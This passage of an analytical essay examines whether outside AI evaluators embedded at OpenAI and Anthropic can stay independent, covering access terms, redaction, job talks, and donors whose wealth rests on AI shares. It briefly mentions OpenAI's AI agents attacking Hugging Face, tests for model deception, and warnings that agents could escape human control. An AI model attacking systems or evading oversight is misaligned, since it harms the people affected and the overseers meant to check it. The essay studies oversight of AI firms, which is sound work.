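| METR | Misbehavior by a model in one large training run | Saved versions of the model and records of its behavior | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | A report on released models only |

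Payment differs among the four organizations. Transluce is taking no payment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. METR also takes no company money for this work. Apollo Research's clients generally pay fair market value. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks like contract work for OpenAI. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not rely on it as an independent check.

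Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

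The committee will receive the unredacted report, but the public will learn nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce found that this model deceived its users and that a released model did not, its public report could include only the reassuring result about the released model. OpenAI also decides which models to release, so it has some control over which results Transluce can publish.

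The pilot has a fixed length, but Transluce's announcement includes no rule on when OpenAI may end it early. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while negotiating access for the second.

### Limits on talking to employees

Apollo Research needs OpenAI's help to publish what OpenAI employees tell it. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo Research could publish this if it found proof in the system's records or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but could not repeat the engineer's claim.

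This rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and rumors, but it also gives the company some control over testimony against it. Another rule makes confidential conversations difficult. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who wanted to report a manager's misconduct might decide not to try.

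Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety, so he has a reason to be critical, but he also knows firsthand how the company treats evaluators.

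OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce agrees with the critics about its own access, describing it as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Such explanations can alert readers to missing evidence but cannot supply it.

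### Job talks at Anthropic and shares in Goodfire

Anthropic paid METR nothing for the November assessment, but METR disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic. She therefore had something to gain personally. Suppose the job would raise her pay by $500,000 a year, and a harsh report would cut her chance of getting it from 60 to 40 percent. Writing that report would then cost her an expected $100,000 in the first year alone.

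Embedding may make job offers to evaluators more common, because managers can watch them work for months before deciding whom to hire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. If a company could not hire an evaluator for a year after her report, for example, she would have less reason to please it. But some good researchers might refuse to become evaluators if it kept them from taking the job they wanted next.

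Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An owner of 1 percent of Goodfire would have received over $50 million from such a sale. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners may still want to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which could make another offer.

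Anthropic's investment in Goodfire raises different concerns because Anthropic, as OpenAI's rival, might benefit from a harsh finding about OpenAI, and even more from learning how OpenAI trains its models. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has influenced Goodfire's work or received such information. Goodfire could reassure outsiders by publishing the size of Anthropic's stake, whether it gives Anthropic any control, and which information Goodfire's investors cannot see.

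### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR had criticized Anthropic before METR staff moved into the company's offices. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review that took the planned changes into account.

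Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. This is evidence against the idea that one unfavorable review is enough to get an evaluator shut out. But Anthropic had just named METR in a public pledge as an example of a suitable evaluator, so excluding it would have been embarrassing.

METR published two more documents on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

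The other document assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

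Anthropic's public wording was consistent with the figure of 1.97, but many readers would have imagined a much lower number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody could have noticed the difference without reading the private report, so the finding depended on access, and financial independence alone could not have produced it.

The finding was partly favorable to Anthropic. Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and METR's figure supported that concern. Investors might also welcome evidence that Anthropic is improving its models quickly. METR agreed with the company about immediate catastrophic risk.

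Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason, and the open letter would also allow companies to protect intellectual property, though only for a limited time.

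Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, whereas EconoTimes describes predefined categories of sensitive information for the embedded team. The assessment may have had different terms, or the categories may be very broad. Publishing the list of categories would show which explanation is right.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redaction matters most for this kind of evidence, because another expert might interpret it differently. The experiments by Moore and colleagues also suggest that bias can affect people's judgment without their noticing. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without exposing Anthropic's secrets to its competitors.

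### Can METR check Anthropic?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges bases the claim about independence partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges observes that accounting rules would generally treat an auditor as conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she audited.

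Recusal could deal with a close personal relationship between an evaluator and an Anthropic employee, but it would be less useful for a shared workplace, which affects everyone in the organization. METR could move its offices, but friendships in a small field would remain, so adding a second team from outside that social circle may be a better remedy.

Staffing is easier to judge now than when Gyges wrote, a month before Anthropic announced METR's access. Six people can investigate a few important claims thoroughly, but they can't watch all of a frontier AI company's training and internal use. If Anthropic chose what they looked at, their reports could leave a misleading impression of what they didn't examine. Evaluators should choose at least some of what they investigate. In its OpenAI assessment, METR sets its own priorities, but only within the training run and access it agreed on with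 OpenAI.

Gyges's most persuasive argument is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The ban on vetoes protects METR's right to publish its findings, but it does not force Anthropic to fix a problem or to admit METR next year.

None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its reviews of Anthropic are evidence that it does not merely endorse what the company tells it. Gyges's suggestion that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight is speculation about motive, and Anthropic's effort to develop a proposal for government support gives some reason to doubt it. Evaluators who signed the open letter also treat embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight.

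### Does access matter more than money?

For METR and Transluce, dependence on access is probably a bigger problem than dependence on funding, because neither takes payment from the companies whose offices it works in. A pooled fund would change little for them, since the companies could still reject their staff, refuse requests for data or decline to renew the arrangement.

Accenture's position is different because it has an interest in selling Claude services. A legal right to enter Anthropic's offices would protect Accenture's access, and a pooled fund would end Anthropic's direct payments, but neither would remove that interest. The most useful rule for Accenture would require it to choose between evaluating Anthropic and helping other businesses use Anthropic's models.

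Anthropic could learn something about the effect of money by asking METR and Accenture to answer the same question independently, with the same data and redaction rules. If Accenture's answers were consistently more favorable over many comparisons, its commercial ties would be one plausible explanation. Its evaluators may also differ from METR's in skills and methods, so adding a third team without commercial ties would make the comparison more informative. It would not reveal any bias that all the teams shared because they feared losing access.

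There is far too little evidence so far to settle the question. METR's May review and its two November documents each contained something Anthropic might not have wanted to hear, but they are only some of METR's reviews of the company. If an evaluator softened 40 percent of its reports at random, any given three would still have a 22 percent chance of all being candid. Companies also have a particular reason to tolerate criticism in the first months, while reporters and lawmakers are watching whether they keep their pledges.

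OpenAI's program had barely begun by early December. Its first real test may come in early 2027, when OpenAI decides how much access to give Transluce for the fuller assessment. If Transluce's first report is critical and OpenAI still grants broader access, other evaluators will have less reason to fear losing their own access for being candid.

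## Donors and foundations whose wealth depends on AI companies

An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money usually relies on foundations and wealthy donors, and many of these have invested in the same companies. Like the companies' employees, these donors could lose money if the evaluator publishes a damaging report. A fall in AI share prices could also shrink many grants at once.

### Who pays for AI safety work

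Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public figures and best guesses, lists roughly $550 million in AI safety grants for 2025. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million of that, almost three quarters. The table shows six of the funders.

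| Funder | Who is behind it | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
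| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |

If these forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to a little over half in 2026, even as its own grants more than double. But some new funders distribute money from existing donors. Lightcone Commons, a fund that Habryka announced in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others who were already supporting the field.

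Funding for evaluations is also concentrated. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Developers did 68 percent of them themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred as funders of the outside evaluators. The funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, though some concentration is expected because funders choose grantees deliberately.

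### What the donors own

In May 2021, Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). By the bulletin's rough figures, the funders these investors support or run made about 85 percent of AI safety grants in 2025. The announcement doesn't show what any of them own now, since they may have sold shares or given them away.

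Current holdings are hard to check. American private foundations list their investments on public tax returns, but individual donors do not have to publish theirs. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, estimates that Moskovitz owned between 0.8 and 2.5 percent of Anthropic, worth $3 billion to $9 billion at the company's January 2026 valuation. It also reports that he moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. If both figures are right, most of the stake stayed outside that vehicle. Moskovitz's original fortune came from shares in Facebook, now Meta, which also develops frontier models.

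The effect of a rise in AI shares depends on who owns them:

- **A donor who owns shares personally** becomes richer and can also give more. This applies to any Anthropic shares that Tallinn has kept. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes the choice of grants, and he pays for them.
- **A foundation that owns shares** has more to spend, but nobody can legally pocket the gain. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025. At the $852 billion valuation that Forbes reported in 2026, each percentage point of OpenAI is worth about $8.5 billion. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes model safety.
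- **A donor who has pledged shares but not yet given them** still owns them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reports. Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic's Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each* gives the estimate on which the next calculation rests. If Anthropic's value rose by 10 percent, each co-founder would gain about $1.7 billion on paper. Someone who kept the pledge would give away $1.3 billion of that and keep more than $300 million.

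Coefficient Giving also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025), now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says it lacks the personal stakes of other parties to the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be true of its staff, but a grantmaker that owns no shares can still depend on a donor who does.

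### What the stock market listings could change

In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger forecasts that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. The forecast starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that Anthropic and OpenAI going public would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10 percent of that each year, it would come to $37 billion.

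Both assumptions could be wrong. If donors spent 5 percent a year, the total would be $18.5 billion. Donors who intend to give may also take years to start. Only part of the money would go to AI safety, since these donors also support causes such as global health. Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much Coefficient Giving will receive, because Anthropic's donors will each decide separately.

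The value of the pledges has risen quickly and could fall just as quickly. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that the co-founders' pledges would be worth $37.8 billion. By June, Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion, and Forbes' estimate of the co-founders' wealth implied that their pledges were worth about $93 billion.

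Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is a fair description of money that donors still hold in AI shares, but an IPO can make funding less dependent on those valuations by letting donors sell their shares and put the proceeds elsewhere. If a donor sells $100 million of Anthropic shares and gives the cash to a foundation, a later fall in Anthropic's share price does not reduce the gift.

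Money from a legitimate AI company also carries less legal risk than FTX's did. Jeff Kaufman, who works at SecureBio, told Transformer that a collapse in AI share prices would not let creditors reclaim donations of legitimately earned equity. Recipients could lose future grants but would probably not have to repay old ones.

### When AI shares fall: an invented example

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million a year and gets $6 million of it from one foundation. The foundation has $2 billion in assets, half of them in AI shares. If those shares fall 60 percent, the foundation loses $600 million, or 30 percent of its assets. If it then cuts all its grants by 30 percent, the evaluator loses $1.8 million, or 18 percent of its budget.

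The table shows how the same fall would affect the evaluator under other arrangements.

| Source of the evaluator's budget | Budget lost |
|---|---|
| 60 percent from the foundation, the rest from funders without AI shares | 18 percent |
| 20 percent from each of five funders, all with half their assets in AI shares | 30 percent |
| 20 percent from the foundation, the rest from funders without AI shares | 6 percent |
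| 60 percent from the foundation, which sold half its AI shares before the fall | 9 percent |

Having five funders makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but doesn't protect it if all five depend on AI companies for their wealth and those companies lose value. An evaluator therefore needs to know where its funders' wealth comes from as well as how many funders it has.

Grants may not fall in proportion to a foundation's assets. The foundation could spend a larger share of what remains to keep its grantees going, or it could protect its commitments to global health and cut AI grants by more than 30 percent.

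Suppose, in the same example, that $400 million of the foundation's assets are shares in one company, and a harsh report by the evaluator lowers that company's value by 5 percent. The foundation loses $20 million, or 1 percent of its assets. If grants fall in proportion, the evaluator loses only $60,000 of its $6 million grant. It therefore has much more to fear from an annoyed funder declining to renew the grant than from the market's reaction to its report.

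Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has had very uneven income. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it, so the drop does not prove that a donor withdrew. Redwood drew on its savings to keep operating. In November 2025, it received $36 million from Coefficient Giving, more than 12 times its 2024 spending. OpenAI later brought in Redwood to analyze the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents.

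### The network of funders and staff

Bak-Coleman traces both the links among investors, charities and evaluators and the movement of people between them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who co-founded the evaluation organization Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a university research center that received effective altruist funding, and ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman argues that such careers are typical of the AI Evaluator Forum's members, with a few exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

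*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics worried that the network would crowd out concerns other than catastrophic risk and benefit the leading AI companies.

A map can show that a tie exists, and Bak-Coleman links each connection to a source so readers can check it. He used AI extensively to build the graphics and asks readers to report errors. If the ties are accurate, the map is good evidence that these evaluators belong to overlapping networks. They may share assumptions about which risks matter, and all of them could miss an error in those assumptions.

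A map of ties between organizations and people does not show how strong each tie is. According to Epoch AI, Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 for work related to FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. The second gift gives Epoch AI far more reason to worry about the donor's opinion, but the map could show both gifts as the same line. A former employee who sold her shares and left in anger may also look the same on the map as one who hopes to return.

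A map of funding ties also can't show whether a tie changed anyone's behavior. If funding from Anthropic's investors created a bias, the evaluators who receive it should judge Anthropic more favorably than other evaluators do, and perhaps judge OpenAI more harshly. Researchers would need many evaluations of each company to detect this pattern.

### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed 40 experts to it in February 2026. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a researcher at Microsoft among the members. Members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

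The rule does not require public disclosure. After the panel's first report in July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but had not disclosed the amounts, the conditions or individual members' interests. They stressed that these gaps were "not evidence of capture". Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

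On September 21, the panel issued a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), a Byline Times investigation, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The acknowledgment moves the dispute from whether such ties exist to how the UN manages them, but it does not establish that the ties changed the brief.

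The UN's published defense relies on disclosure and on members serving in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General told the panel that its members would work independently of any government, company or institution, with conflict-of-interest safeguards. A member serving in a personal capacity does not take instructions from an employer, but still keeps any salary, shares or hopes of a future grant.

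The brief's content is also a poor guide to whether the donor influenced it, because it is unclear which conclusions the donor would prefer. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a mysterious fault in the model, which shifted blame away from OpenAI and made its technology seem more powerful. On that reading, the brief suited AI companies. But the panel also warned that AI agents could escape human control, attributed the agents' behavior to deliberate corporate choices and discussed making companies liable for harm. An investor could reasonably see this as bad for AI shares.

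The critics also have ties. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear beneath the July article, but they do not refute its arguments, which readers can check for themselves.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) raises a related concern about Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chairs the UN panel. Bengio also chaired a report for the British government, joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project and leads a research project that the Alignment Project funds. Kahl argues that each role may follow its own rules while nobody checks how they fit together. Because OpenAI has given money to the Alignment Project, a map could also connect OpenAI to Bengio, but that connection would not establish that OpenAI's money reached his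 project or that the company had any say in the grant. A single public declaration covering all of an expert's roles would let readers judge such connections without assembling them themselves.

### Defenses of AI-linked money

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This is a good answer to the charge that donors want to enrich themselves, but only for the shares they have moved. A charity that holds AI shares also has a reason to want them to rise, because it can then do more good as it sees it. Its staff may want this more than a private investor would, since they can see the gain as lives saved.

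Another defense is that the largest grants come with few conditions. Epoch AI's $22.7 million in general support, for example, leaves it free to choose its projects. But participants in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment favored gift givers even though the gifts came without conditions, and an organization that has hired staff with such a grant will want another.

Funders also influence the field by deciding which organizations exist. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's recruiters explain that its staff identify gaps, recruit founders and help them start new projects, including more third-party auditors. A funder that does this can choose founders who already share its views, so it doesn't need to pressure anyone. This resembles Holman and Bruner's industrial selection, though a foundation may choose founders for their skill and still end up with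 ones who share its views.

Defenders can point out that these donors support work that could hurt AI companies. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could lower the value of AI companies' shares. This is strong evidence that owning such shares does not always make a donor protect their value. It also means some donors may welcome alarming findings more than reassuring ones.

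Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone does not prove that motive, since Coefficient Giving may think the group's campaigns are ineffective. Transformer reported her accusation even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is weak evidence that grantees can publish criticism of the donor.

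The most practical defense of accepting this money is that the field would have very little funding without it. Grants from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences alone made up about four fifths of the field's 2025 total. Berger told Smith that organizations such as Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. The field as a whole therefore has a convincing reason to accept the money, but an evaluator about to judge Anthropic still has good reason to avoid funding from Anthropic's investors.

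### Ways to reduce the dependence

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that a large share of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, and says other donors could correct their blind spots. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help them get there. Matching makes outside gifts more valuable, but it also increases the loss if a donor leaves. If an evaluator takes no more than half its budget from Coefficient Giving, losing a $1 million donor could also cost it $1 million from Coefficient Giving.

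*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that a dominant funder is a single point of failure, and that separate teams of grantmakers would make more independent judgments. Splitting one fortune between two foundations could make judgments more independent, but protecting funding from a fall in AI shares would require donors who made their money outside AI.

GiveWell, which started Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, lets Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cover at most 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). The cap does not apply to money that GiveWell passes on to other charities. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* argues that a recent gift of this kind left the two organizations exposed to the same volatile source of wealth. An AI evaluator that also makes grants would need to cap funding for both its operations and its grants.

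Coefficient Giving says its staff must disclose close relationships that could affect the grants they investigate. Its policy defines a conflict of interest as one between a person's private interests and their duties at the organization. This definition fits a grantmaker whose friend applies for money better than it fits a donor who owns shares in a company that a grantee will test.

A donor could remove that interest by selling the shares. But a donor who sold Anthropic shares at the $380 billion valuation would have missed a large rise within months and had less money for grants. Shares in private companies can also be hard to sell. A narrower rule would be easier to follow. It could require a foundation to sell only its shares in companies that its grantees evaluate, or to let a separate funder support those evaluations.

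An endowment would protect an evaluator from both the donor and the market, provided the evaluator controlled the money and invested it outside AI. To spend $10 million a year at a 4 percent spending rate, it would need $250 million. That is enormous for a nonprofit but less than 1 percent of one year's giving under Berger's forecast. A broad stock market fund would still leave the evaluator partly exposed to AI, because large technology companies make up much of the market. An evaluator with guaranteed income would also need outside checks on its work, since no funder could withdraw support if the work became careless.

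Few evaluators can persuade a donor to sell shares or provide an endowment. It is more realistic to ask for three years of funding in advance, in cash. The evaluator in the example would ask the foundation for $18 million. With that money in hand, it could publish a harsh report in the first year without worrying about the next payment, and it would have two years to find other supporters if AI shares fell.
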